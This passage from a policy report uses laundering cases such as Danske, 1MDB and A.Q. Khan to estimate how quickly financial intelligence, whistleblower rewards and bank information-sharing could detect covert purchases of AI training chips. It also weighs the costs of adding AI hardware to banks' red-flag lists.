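The next table compares how the schemes worked and who exposed them. Danske's total includes lawful payments, and the sums for 1MDB and North Korea are alleged.

| Scheme | Sum | Concealment | Who broke it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danske Estonia | About €200 billion | Shell companies, false accounts | An employee inside the bank, journalists in public |
| 1MDB | Over $4.5 billion | Shell companies, accounts in several countries | A business partner's former employee, through a journalist |
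| TD Bank (Sze network) | Over $470 million | Other people's accounts, bribed staff | Federal drug-money investigators |
| Foreign Trade Bank | Over $2.5 billion | More than 250 front companies | US investigators; their first lead is not public |
| A.Q. Khan | Up to $100 million from Libya alone | Front companies in Dubai, false end uses | British and American intelligence |

The delays depend on what counts as a warning and an action. Here, a warning is the earliest known sign that should have made a responsible person look closer. An action is the first step that closed the business, seized a large part of the assets or brought the organisers to court.

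| Scheme | Start | First warning | Action | Public exposure | Start to warning | Warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danske Estonia | February 2007, when Danske took over | 2007 | Late 2015 | March 2017 | Months | About 8 years |
| 1MDB | September 2009 | October 2009 | July 2016 | February 2015 | 1 month | 6 years 9 months |
| TD Bank | January 2018 | August 2020 | February 2022 | May 2024 | 2 years 7 months | 1 year 6 months |
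| Foreign Trade Bank | March 2013 | March 2013, the sanctions listing | May 2020 | May 2020 | None | 7 years 2 months |
| A.Q. Khan | 1987 | 1995 | October 2003 | February 2004 | About 8 years | About 8 years |

The median delay from the start of a scheme to a warning is a few months, while the median from warning to action is about seven years. Choosing different dates would change individual rows. For example, TD's tellers may well have complained before August 2020, and counting from Butler's date of April 2000 would cut Khan's delay from warning to action to three and a half years, which is still longer than most covert training runs would need.

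### Missing alarms and ignored alarms

If nobody warns about a scheme, governments need better detection, such as new red flags, software that checks more payments, and customs data that banks can use. If somebody warns about it and nobody acts, more warnings will mostly be ignored too. The remedy then is to send the warning to a person who gains nothing from ignoring it, set a deadline for a response, and punish those who miss it.

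Danske needed both remedies. The branch checked its customers mostly by hand because the bank had decided in 2008 that moving it to the group's computer system would cost too much. By 2018 Bruun & Hjejle had examined about 6,200 customers and found the vast majority suspicious. The branch had reported only 653 of its roughly 10,000 foreign customers. If 5,000 of those examined were suspicious, the branch had reported at most 13% of them. Yet even a few of the warnings that reached headquarters would have justified closing the business. The business was very profitable, and the people who reassured headquarters were often the ones earning the money.

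Warnings about 1MDB reached people with the power to act, but those accused of benefiting were close to the government. An FIU that answered to the same government would have struggled too. This is the most worrying parallel for an AI treaty, because a state might be running the covert cluster itself. Warnings would then need to reach another government, as they did when American prosecutors took up the 1MDB case.

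Investigators reading the files afterwards know which warning email mattered, but a compliance officer at the time may have had hundreds of similar ones that led nowhere. This is a better excuse for a bank that overlooked an odd wire transfer than for Danske, which had received warnings from a central bank, two regulators, a correspondent bank and its own employee.

Khan's case involved a deliberate delay. Watching a network can reveal more customers and suppliers, and the ship's cargo probably helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programme. Waiting is much riskier with a training run, because shutting down the cluster after the run finishes doesn't remove the model.

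### Time enough to stop a training run

Training on 10,000 H100s takes from 29 days (for 10²⁵ FLOP) to 290 days (for 10²⁶), but investigators also have the time the buyer spends buying the chips and preparing a site. In 2024 the AI company xAI said it had installed 100,000 GPUs in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. A covert buyer would probably be slower. The purchase and construction times below are assumptions.

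| Stage | Fast project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | 2 months | 12 months |
| Preparing the site and installing them | 4 months | 12 months |
| Training | 29 days | 290 days |
| Total | About 7 months | About 34 months |

The quickest of the five cases took 49 months from start to action. If investigators took that long to act against a covert cluster, the slow project would be finished more than a year before they acted.

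Prompt action on the first warning would have changed this. Warnings as early as those at Danske, 1MDB and the Foreign Trade Bank would have come in time to stop even the seven-month project. The first warning at TD came after 31 months, which would have been soon enough to stop only the slow project, and the first warning about Khan would have come far too late to stop either.

Laundering is easier to catch than a covert chip purchase in some ways and harder in others. Launderers have to keep moving money, so banks get another chance to notice each month, whereas a chip buyer may pay once and stop. But once €200 billion has passed through an account in Estonia, nothing is left there to inspect, while a cluster of chips stays in a building and draws power. Governments that thought some AI training was dangerous enough to ban might also act faster than they did over Russian money in Tallinn.

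### The schemes nobody counts

These five cases are not a representative sample. Leaving out undiscovered schemes, some of which may have run longer than any of the five, makes the delays look too short. Schemes that investigators caught within weeks are also missing, because they rarely lead to a multibillion-dollar guilty plea or a book, and their absence makes the delays look too long.

Choosing cases by size adds to the second problem, because a scheme grows as it runs. If Malaysia had acted on the directors' objections in October 2009, the 1MDB theft would have been about $700 million, less than a sixth of the eventual total, which is still large but would have been much less famous. In Singapore's S$3 billion laundering case of 2023, by contrast, reports from banks helped police begin their investigation.

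The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey provides a broader sample, with 1,921 cases of workplace fraud from 138 countries. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was detected, and tips exposed 43% of the cases, far more than any other method. This sample also includes only frauds that came to light, and most involved much less money than a cluster costs. It still suggests that the delays in the famous cases are well above average. Detection after 12 months would be soon enough to stop the slow project, but not the fast one.

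### How much criminal money governments intercept

The best-known estimate of how much laundered money authorities seize or freeze comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. In 2011 it estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's GDP, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of this. The share was probably about 0.2%, or roughly $3 billion a year.

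Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, was harsher still. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), he calculated that the whole system affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances. He compared about $3 billion of recovered money with roughly $3 trillion of criminal proceeds a year.

Both figures divide the amount seized by a guess at the total amount of criminal money. Many countries publish no complete data on seizures, and nobody can observe the total, which the UN office inferred by combining older estimates. If the true total were half as large, the share seized would double. Pol also relied partly on the UN's work, so his result is not independent confirmation of the UN figure. The EU's police agency, Europol, got somewhat higher figures using member states' own seizure data for 2010 to 2014, though it also had to estimate criminal profits.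 It calculated that authorities froze about 2.2% of those profits and finally confiscated 1.1%.

Defenders of the system add that the amount of money seized is a poor measure of what the system achieves. Checks may deter some crimes, and bank records help to convict people whose money is never found. Pol replies that politicians should have to demonstrate these benefits rather than assume them. That is a reasonable demand, but the lack of good evidence for deterrence does not show that the checks deter no one.

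The low percentages are also a poor guide to the chance of finding a cluster. A government can learn exactly who laundered some money and still recover none of it because the owner has spent it abroad. With a cluster, most of the difficulty is in locating the chips. The share recovered also varies greatly between cases. US authorities had seized about $63 million linked to the Foreign Trade Bank network by 2020, or 2.5% of the alleged total. In the 1MDB case they have seized over $1.7 billion, nearly 38%. Much of the 1MDB money had gone into assets that are hard to hide, including mansions, paintings and a $260 million yacht. GPUs are also physical goods, but they are easier to hide than a yacht.

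The UN's 0.2% is therefore not comparable to the 25% of smuggled chips that Epoch AI assumes are detected, because the UN figure is a share of money seized and Epoch AI's is a share of chips detected by any means. Neither figure measures the chance of finding a particular buyer in time.

### Paying people who know

Employees and former employees were decisive in exposing the Danske and 1MDB schemes. Danske left several of Wilkinson's allegations out of its follow-up. Justo had asked for $2 million for his files, and a Thai court jailed him for trying to blackmail PetroSaudi. He served about 18 months. A legal reward scheme for whistleblowers would have given both men another way to report what they knew.

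The United States already has several whistleblower reward programmes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By late 2024 it had awarded over $2.2 billion. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits the programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Some of those violations might have come to light anyway, so the rewards may not account for the full amount.

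Comparing industries gives better evidence. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the law lets them claim part of any money recovered for the government, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that the rewards matter.

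Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 47 people that year, mostly for much older tips. An agency that investigates chip smuggling would need enough staff to find the useful tips. Companies object that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government instead of reporting internally. The Danske case is a strong reply to that objection, since Wilkinson reported internally and the bank told no regulator.

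FinCEN's own whistleblower programme has been slow to start. Congress created it at the beginning of 2021 and expanded it in 2022. FinCEN did not propose detailed rules until 2026, more than five years after the programme's creation, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026). FinCEN opened a website for tips in February 2026 and would pay awards from a $300 million fund, according to McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026). The proposed awards use a version of the SEC formula, again ranging from 10% to 30%.

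The whistleblower programme mainly covers money laundering, sanctions and some newer rules on investment and data, according to Akin's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections* (2026). A bank employee could therefore claim a reward for exposing a bank that ignored a smuggler's payments. A warehouse worker who saw the GPUs being relabelled might have more trouble claiming one, because an export violation is a different offence.

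The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would fill that gap with a reward programme at BIS. According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open a secure website within 120 days of the bill becoming law and start a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip. It would also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collected and protect them from retaliation.

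The Senate took up the final text on 20 May 2026, as congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows. It passed the bill unanimously that week, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). But The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026) reports that in November, three House committee chairmen named four chip bills they wanted in the annual defence act, and this bill was not among them. It was also not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders cleared for the package in early December.

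The reward would depend on how much the smuggler could pay. At the maximum fine of twice the transaction's value, Hao Global's $55.6 million order would bring a penalty of about $111 million, and an informant could receive $11 million to $33 million. If BIS collected only $500,000 from a company with no other assets, the informant would get $50,000 to $150,000. A foreign government that ran a secret cluster would probably pay no fine.

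An AI treaty could avoid this by offering a fixed sum for the location of an unregistered cluster. The US State Department already offers up to $5 million for information that disrupts North Korea's financial networks, whether or not anyone pays a fine. A $5 million reward would be less than 2% of the price of 10,000 H100s. Informants in some countries would also need a safe way to leave with their families, which may matter more to them than the money.

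Rewards for reporting a cluster are worth trying even if they tempt very few people. Suppose 50 people know enough to expose a cluster, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 39%. If a reward raised each person's chance to 2%, that figure would rise to 64%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely if they all fear the same police.

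The bill's 60-day limit would still need to be shorter, because 10,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP before BIS had to open an investigation.

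## Sharing financial intelligence between countries and with banks

A tip about a covert cluster may name a company that got its money from abroad. The FIU that receives the tip can search its own country's records, but it has to ask a foreign FIU to find out who sent the money. Most FIUs make these requests through the Egmont Group, an association founded in 1995 that runs a secure network for its members. It had 186 members after four African FIUs joined in July 2026, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

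### A request from one FIU to another

Suppose a trading company in Singapore received $35 million from an investment firm in Dubai, and Singapore's FIU wants to know who owns the firm. It sends a request to the Emirati FIU over the secure network. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which are binding on members, require Singapore's FIU to describe the case, explain its connection with the UAE and give a reason for the request. The request must also be specific. In a brochure, the Egmont Group (2025) tells FIUs to avoid "fishing expeditions", so Singapore could ask about the Dubai firm but not for a list of every Emirati company that has bought AI servers. This protects honest customers, but it also makes the network of little use until somebody has a name to ask about.

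The Emirati FIU should then make the same inquiries it would in a domestic case, such as searching its SARs and asking the firm's bank for records. Singapore's FIU may use the answer only for the purpose stated in its request, and may pass it to the police named there unless the Emirati FIU explicitly refuses. It needs the Emirati FIU's permission for any other use, such as showing the answer to a court.

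Even with permission, the answer is usually a summary, but a court normally wants the bank's original records. Prosecutors get those through mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one government to another that often takes months. Many countries help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. FATF found that Singapore makes about a quarter as many of these requests as it receives, according to Caproasia's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Singapore Money Laundering Evaluation* (2026). The imbalance may partly reflect how much foreign money passes through Singapore.

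The principles encourage FIUs to send at least an interim answer, which may be partial or negative, within 30 business days (six weeks). An FIU can ask for a quicker reply by marking a request as urgent, but the other FIU only has to make its best efforts. 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over four weeks, so the run could finish before even an interim answer arrives.

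FIUs can also volunteer information to each other. The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026) counts 106,736 such disclosures in 2024, almost five times the 22,625 requests. Volunteered information is especially useful against a hidden purchase, because the receiving FIU may not know that it has anything to ask about. Members also received about 22.6 million suspicious activity reports that year, roughly a thousand for every request they sent abroad. Many of those reports probably concerned purely domestic matters, so the ratio doesn't measure how many foreign connections FIUs missed.

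The number of requests may have stayed almost flat between 2017 and 2024, even though more than 20 FIUs joined the group between 2018 and 2024. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange* gives 22,538 exchanges in 2017, but the comparison holds only if that figure counts the same thing as the 2024 one, which is uncertain.

Many FIUs cannot stop a payment themselves. Of the 139 that answered an Egmont survey in 2025, 97 could suspend transactions and 58 could freeze funds. FIUs without these powers have to persuade another authority to act before the money leaves. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which records the findings of a summit of officials, banks and researchers, says that FIUs also receive reports they cannot match across borders, while banks hold back information that the law often lets them share.

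### China and Vietnam

A worldwide ban would need China's cooperation, but mainland China does not belong to the Egmont Group. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan are members, and none of the units that joined in July 2026 was Chinese. According to AML Intelligence (2020), FATF had recommended that China apply for membership unconditionally, but China had not done so by 2020. Part of the reason is probably that Taiwan has been a member since 1998, and Beijing generally objects to organisations that treat Taiwan as a separate member.

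China can still exchange information with individual countries. JD Supra reports that FinCEN and its Chinese counterpart signed a memorandum in December 2015 that created a framework for sharing information on financial crime. Such memorandums generally do not oblige either side to answer a particular request, and relations between the two governments have worsened since then.

The structure of China's FIU is another difficulty. The FIU consists of a central analysis centre, an anti-money-laundering bureau and 36 provincial divisions of the central bank, according to the Eurasian Group's *People's Republic of China*. In 2020 FATF still rated China only partially compliant with its standard on FIUs, and GRC World Forums reports that FATF thought the decentralised system lacked the power to analyse suspicious activity adequately. That judgement may be out of date. FATF is evaluating China again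 between November 2025 and February 2027, according to an expert quoted in ECNS's *Latest AML rules to lift security* (2026).

China also has a new tool that could help it enforce a treaty it had signed. Since February 2026, everyone in China has had to stop providing money or financial services to people and organisations on three lists. Two cover terrorism and UN sanctions. China's central bank draws up the third, which covers those it considers a high money-laundering risk. If Chinese law treated prohibited training as a crime that could underlie money laundering, the central bank could perhaps list the buyers behind a covert cluster without waiting for the UN Security Council.

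Vietnam is not a member of the Egmont Group either, although shipment records suggest that traders diverted Nvidia chips through the country. Hong Kong's membership partly makes up for mainland China's absence. An American investigator could have asked Hong Kong's FIU about Fortune Global, the logistics company that sent $1.5 million to Hao Global, but would have needed another channel to ask about a customer in Shenzhen.

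### Asking the banks directly

A government can search for a name much faster within its own country. Under section 314(a) of the USA Patriot Act of 2001, FinCEN can send the names of suspects to more than 14,000 financial institutions. The institutions check accounts from the past 12 months and certain transactions from the past six, and must report any match within two weeks. Investigators can then compel the banks that reported matches to produce records. The law limits these requests to terrorism and significant money laundering, so a suspected export violation would not be enough without evidence of laundering.

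FinCEN says that about 95% of the requests on which investigators sent feedback contributed to arrests or indictments. This figure probably overstates how useful the system is, because investigators use it in serious cases where they already have a suspect, and they may be more likely to send feedback when a case succeeds. The six-month limit on transaction searches could also cause a bank to miss a payment for a covert cluster. If the buyer made a single payment eight months ago and then closed the account, the bank would find the account but might not have to search for the payment.

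Section 314(b) lets banks share information voluntarily. A bank that registers with FinCEN can ask another registered institution about a customer if it suspects money laundering or terrorist activity, and the law protects both from being sued for sharing. They may not tell each other whether they have filed a SAR. Hao Global's bank, for example, could have asked Lenovo's bank about the $1.5 million deposit. It could not have used Section 314(b) to ask Fortune Global's bank in Hong Kong, because the law covers only institutions in the United States.

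Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which began in 2015, brings police and banks together to discuss live cases. A bank in the group can tell police what it knows about a suspect before they have enough evidence for a court order. The National Crime Agency, which runs the taskforce, credited it in the early 2020s with supporting more than 950 investigations, which contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of £86 million. Banks also identified more than 7,400 suspect accounts. The agency was describing its own scheme, and nobody knows how many of the arrests would have happened without it. LexisNexis' *NECC publishes 2024–2025 Annual Report on economic crime activity and system performance* reports a significant increase in disruptions and convictions in the partnership's tenth year, but those results cover Britain's whole response to economic crime.

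Singapore's COSMIC platform is the closest existing model for detecting covert purchases of compute. It opened on 1 April 2024 and lets banks share information about customers who show red flags, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, set it up with six large commercial banks. It first focused on the misuse of companies, trade-based money laundering and proliferation financing, and a hidden chip purchase could resemble any of them.

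A bank can use COSMIC to ask another bank about a customer, send information unprompted, or place an alert on a customer it has decided to drop, so that the customer cannot simply open an account at another bank. The more serious kinds of sharing require stronger red flags. There is little public evidence yet of what the platform has helped detect.

### Singapore's S$3 billion case

Singapore also has the best example of suspicious transaction reports working as intended. On 15 August 2023, more than 400 police officers raided homes and arrested ten foreigners, originally from China, over the proceeds of crimes such as illegal online gambling abroad. Police eventually seized or froze about S$3 billion of assets, including houses, cars, gold and bank deposits.

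In October that year, Josephine Teo, a minister, told Parliament how the investigation began. In 2021 police noticed suspicious activity, including suspected forged documents that customers had given banks to explain their wealth. Some of the information came from suspicious transaction reports by banks and other companies. In early 2022 police began a broader inquiry and found a network of people, some of them relatives. They kept the inquiry to a small group of officers so that the suspects would not flee.

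The reports therefore helped police notice separate customers and investigate them as a group. Police also had other sources, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The inquiry took between 20 and 31 months from the first signs to the raids, depending on when in 2021 the signs appeared. If the first signs had appeared when the buyer started ordering chips, an inquiry of that length would have been soon enough to stop the 34-month cluster project described earlier, but far too late to stop the seven-month project.

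All ten defendants pleaded guilty and received prison sentences of 13 to 17 months. They forfeited about S$944 million, and 15 other suspects outside Singapore later surrendered about S$1.85 billion. Singapore thus recovered over 90% of the S$3 billion, whereas the UN estimated that authorities worldwide intercept roughly 0.2% of laundered money. Much of the wealth was in property and bank accounts that police could seize once they knew who owned them.

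In July 2025, MAS fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million after finding that they had overlooked or failed to pursue inconsistencies in customers' explanations of where their wealth came from. Most had also failed to properly review transactions that their own software had flagged, and some did too little about customers after reporting them. The fines came to less than 1% of the S$3 billion, and FATF considered them too low, according to Comsure's *FATF Praises Singapore AML* (2026).

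COSMIC might have helped the banks compare what the customers had told them, but it opened seven months after the raids and initially covered commercial customers, while much of this money was private wealth. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) describes Singapore's system as competent and open to new solutions, but calls for more consistent results. Singapore has one of the better systems and still took about two years on a case involving people who lived there, so most other countries would probably take longer on one involving a company that exists only on paper.

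### A cluster bought through three countries

Suppose the $35 million that reached the Singapore trading company was a loan to buy 1,000 H100s. The company pays a local distributor for 125 servers, and the distributor ships them to a warehouse in Malaysia. A Malaysian company rents the warehouse and spends about $58,000 a month on electricity, using money from the same Dubai firm. One person secretly controls all three companies.

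| Who holds information | What it can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai firm's bank | A $35 million loan to Singapore and monthly payments to Malaysia | What the two companies do with the money |
| Singapore company's bank | The loan arriving, then a payment to a distributor | Who controls the lender and where the servers went |
| Distributor's bank | $35 million from a new customer | Where the customer got the money |
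| Malaysian company's bank | Money from Dubai, spent on rent and electricity | Any purchase of servers |
| Correspondent bank in New York | Dollar payments from Dubai to both countries, if both pass through it | What the payments were for |
| FIU in each country | Whatever local banks have reported | Payments that no local bank reported |

Investigators need to learn that the Dubai firm funded both companies, that the $35 million bought 1,000 H100s, and that the distributor delivered them to the Malaysian warehouse. The Dubai bank can supply the first fact and the distributor the other two, so the case depends as much on the distributor's records as on any bank's.

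COSMIC could help with the middle of the chain if both Singapore accounts were at participating banks. The trading company's bank could ask the distributor's bank about the payment and learn that the distributor specialised in AI servers. A US correspondent bank might notice the link between Singapore and Malaysia, and could share information under section 314(b) with a second American bank if that bank handled some of the payments.

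The Egmont route is slower. Suppose the trading company's bank files a report after 30 days. Singapore's FIU then asks the UAE who owns the Dubai firm, waits six weeks, and asks Malaysia about the warehouse:

- One request after the other: 30 + 42 + 42 = 114 days after the payment
- Both requests at once: 30 + 42 = 72 days

If the buyer had the chips running within a month, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP around day 59, before either set of answers arrived. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would last until about day 320, leaving investigators more than 200 days to find and inspect the warehouse. Egmont's ordinary timetable could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, provided the FIUs answer fully the first time, but would probably be too slow for the strictest limit.

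Automatic matching could reduce the need for FIUs to know in advance whom to ask about. European FIUs already have a tool that compares coded lists of names, which lets one unit learn that another has information on the same company without seeing the rest of its database. The Egmont Group is developing a matching system for its own network. In this example, the system might find the Dubai firm's name in both Singaporean and Malaysian reports, but only if both banks had filed one. If each bank independently had a 30% chance of filing, a match would be possible only 9% of the time. The true figure might be lower, because the Malaysian bank sees only modest monthly bills.

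### Privacy, complicit governments and the missing offence

Sharing can harm honest customers, because a bank that hears a suspicion about a company from a competitor may close the company's account without checking. MAS expects banks to make their own assessment first, but the customer will usually not know what the other bank said. Sharing also conflicts with data protection, which has already limited one project. Five Dutch banks set up a joint company in 2020 to monitor their business customers' transactions, but began to wind it down in 2024 after a new EU regulation restricted such sharing mainly to higher-risk customers.

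The Egmont Group (2026) acknowledges that legal uncertainty and the practical difficulty of sharing data are among the main constraints on partnerships with banks. It recommends techniques that find patterns without exposing the underlying records. A narrower rule for chips would avoid much of the problem by letting banks share information only about buyers of AI servers above a certain value, which would affect thousands of companies rather than millions of customers.

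Sharing intelligence is harder when a government is running the cluster or protecting whoever is. If officials in Dubai were complicit in this example, Singapore's request would warn them that investigators had found the trading company. The Egmont principles let an FIU withhold information from a counterpart that cannot protect it, but a useful request has to contain names. Russia's FIU remained on the Egmont list even after FATF suspended the country's membership in 2023. Investigators could start with the distributor, Malaysia and the New York correspondent bank, and ask Dubai only after inspectors had secured the warehouse. They could not do this if the buyer, the seller and the site were all in the complicit country.

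The lack of an agreed offence would hinder cooperation even between friendly governments. Egmont members must be able to cooperate on money laundering, the crimes behind it and terrorist financing. Secretly amassing 1,000 chips is none of these today if the money is lawful and the buyer breaks no export rule. The Emirati FIU could therefore decline to search for Singapore, or it could answer but refuse to let Singapore pass the information to the police because the matter fell outside Emirati anti-money-laundering law.

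If the trading company lied to the distributor about who would use the servers, Singapore could treat that as fraud, as it has done in its own chip case, and ask other FIUs about the money. If an AI treaty made prohibited training a crime that can underlie money laundering, FIUs could exchange information about it under the existing Egmont principles even when nobody had lied. The treaty would still need a separate channel to China, with its own reply deadlines, unless China joined the Egmont Group.

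## What it would cost to put AI hardware on banks' red-flag lists

An alert about AI hardware would add more reports to a system that already produces more than investigators can read. In the 2025 fiscal year, US banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A new red flag would take up more staff time, and it could also lead banks to close honest companies' accounts.

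### How many reports investigators use

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The 4% follow-up rate that critics usually quote for SARs comes from Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their own lobby group. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. The 4% is the median among the banks that kept count of how many SARs investigators followed up on.

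That figure probably understates how useful SARs are, because a bank learns of a follow-up only if someone contacts it. An analyst may find a report by searching for a name in FinCEN's database and never contact the bank. Authorised users searched the database almost 64 million times in 2025.

Figures from investigators look better but have their own bias. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that in 88.6% of the investigations the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business. Only 11.7% began with such a report, usually a SAR. This gap fits the chip cases, where bank records were most useful once investigators had a name. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the reports have become less valuable for four years in a row.

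FinCEN linked 137,153 reports filed from 2020 to 2024, covering about $312 billion, to Chinese money-laundering networks, according to Payment Expert's *US watchdog warns on Chinese cartel cash in payments*. That is more than 500 a week, compared with six a week under the Russian export-control alert. The median report concerned about $86,000, less than a third of the price of one H100 server. A broad FinCEN alert on AI hardware could give its analysts a similar number of reports to review.

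### A thousand false alarms for eight true ones

Suppose companies make 20,000 large purchases of AI servers a year, ten of them covert, and banks adopt a rule that flags 80% of the covert purchases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. All these numbers are invented.

- 80% × 10 = 8 true alarms
- 5% × 19,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms
- 8 ÷ 1,008 ≈ 0.8%, or one true alarm in 126

Honest buyers outnumber covert ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate means the rule produces far more false alarms than true ones. Cutting the error rate to 1% would still leave 200 false alarms.

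A second check can greatly improve the ratio. The bank could ask each flagged customer for a data-centre lease and an installation plan. Suppose 90% of the honest buyers can supply them, and one of the eight covert buyers passes with forged papers. The bank then files SARs on the remaining 107 buyers, and inspectors visit each site.

| Stage | Covert buyers still under suspicion | Honest buyers still under suspicion | Cost of the stage |
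|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the purchase | 8 | 1,000 | Small |
| Bank asks for documents, three hours per customer | 7 | 100 | $300,000 |
| Bank files SARs on those who fail | 7 | 100 | $230,000 |
| Inspectors visit, at $10,000 a site | 6 | 5 | $1.07 million |

The costs assume that staff time is worth $100 an hour and that a SAR takes 21.41 hours, a figure from another Bank Policy Institute survey. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* notes that FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. Filing SARs on all 1,008 alerts without asking any questions would cost about $2.2 million on the banks' estimate but only $200,000 on FinCEN's. On FinCEN's estimate, the questions would cost more than they saved. But without them, investigators would have to find eight covert buyers among 1,008 reports instead of seven among 107.

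The exercise costs $1.6 million, or about $270,000 for each covert purchase it exposes, which is less than the price of one server. Staff time is therefore a weak objection to the rule. But two of the assumptions are optimistic. Forged leases might fool more than one bank in eight, since the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly got false leases past a manufacturer's compliance staff. The example also assumes that banks know which payments are for AI servers. If they had to apply the rule to a million payments to electronics companies, they would raise 50,000 false alarms for the same eight true ones, and asking for documents would cost $15 million.

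### Why a bank would rather drop the customer

The larger burden falls on the honest buyers whom the rule flags, because a bank can close their accounts instead of investigating them. Under the 2024 export guidance, a bank that knowingly handles payment for an illegal export risks a fine of up to twice the transaction's value. For a small cloud company that spends $8.75 million on 250 H100s, that would be $17.5 million. If one buyer in 2,000 is covert, the bank's expected fine is up to $8,750. Once the software has flagged the company, the probability that it is covert rises to one in 126 and that maximum rises to about $139,000, while the bank may earn only $5,000 a year from the account.

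This overstates the danger, because BIS might never discover the violation and would have to show that the bank knew of it. But a bank that has just raised an alert will find it harder to claim ignorance. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told senators on behalf of the large banks that harsh penalties and high compliance costs were making banks leave whole regions and lines of business. Banks have an interest in making this claim, but other evidence supports it.

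Firms that send migrants' money home have had particular trouble keeping bank accounts. In 2018 GAO published interviews with 12 American money transmitters that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 said they had lost accounts, and nine said they had moved some money outside the banking system, for example by cash courier. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common the problem was, but they show that customers who lose their accounts may keep moving money where banks can't see it. A GPU buyer who lost an account might turn to stablecoins.

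Banks delay charities' payments more often than they close their accounts. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, published a random-sample survey of 305 American non-profits working abroad. Two-thirds reported some difficulty with banks, most commonly slow transfers, extra fees or unusual requests for documents. About 6% had lost an account. A delay of several weeks may be tolerable for an established cloud company but could put a start-up out of business if it has promised computing power to its first customers.

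The best statistical evidence concerns correspondent banks. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar (2020), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, found from payment-message data covering almost every country that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money lost more of them. The data cannot show how many closures cut off criminals and how many cut off ordinary trade.

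*Broken Relationships*, by Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the harm. It studies exporters in emerging Europe whose banks lost correspondent banks after stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules. Those companies exported less and only partly made up for this with domestic sales, so their revenue and employment fell. A company that imports servers depends on the same payment links.

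The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy identified small money transmitters, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little correspondent business as the customers most often affected. It named profitability as the main reason banks drop customers. Its recommendations included clearer supervision and a study of whether banks should have to give notice before closing an account. Notice would give an honest cloud company time to find another bank, but it would also warn a covert buyer.

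Chip buyers would probably fare better than money transmitters, since a company borrowing $8.75 million is a more attractive customer than one that sends $200 transfers. The harm would be concentrated among small or unusual buyers:

- Start-ups and small cloud companies would trigger the trial flags for company age and sudden funding, and few earn their bank enough to justify a long investigation.
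- Universities often buy one large cluster when a grant arrives and then nothing for years, so the payment looks out of character. Their long banking history should help them.
- Buyers in poorer countries may depend on a local bank with only one or two US correspondents. If those refuse the payment, the buyer may have no other way to send dollars.

Such a rule would barely affect Alphabet or Microsoft, so it could concentrate more computing power in the largest companies, which can already do the most training.

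### The US turn towards lighter reporting

The US government has recently been trying to reduce both reporting and account closures. President Trump's August 2025 order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise banks, and to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, their religion or lawful business that the bank disliked for political reasons. The order would give little protection to a cloud company whose bank dropped it because checking it cost too much.

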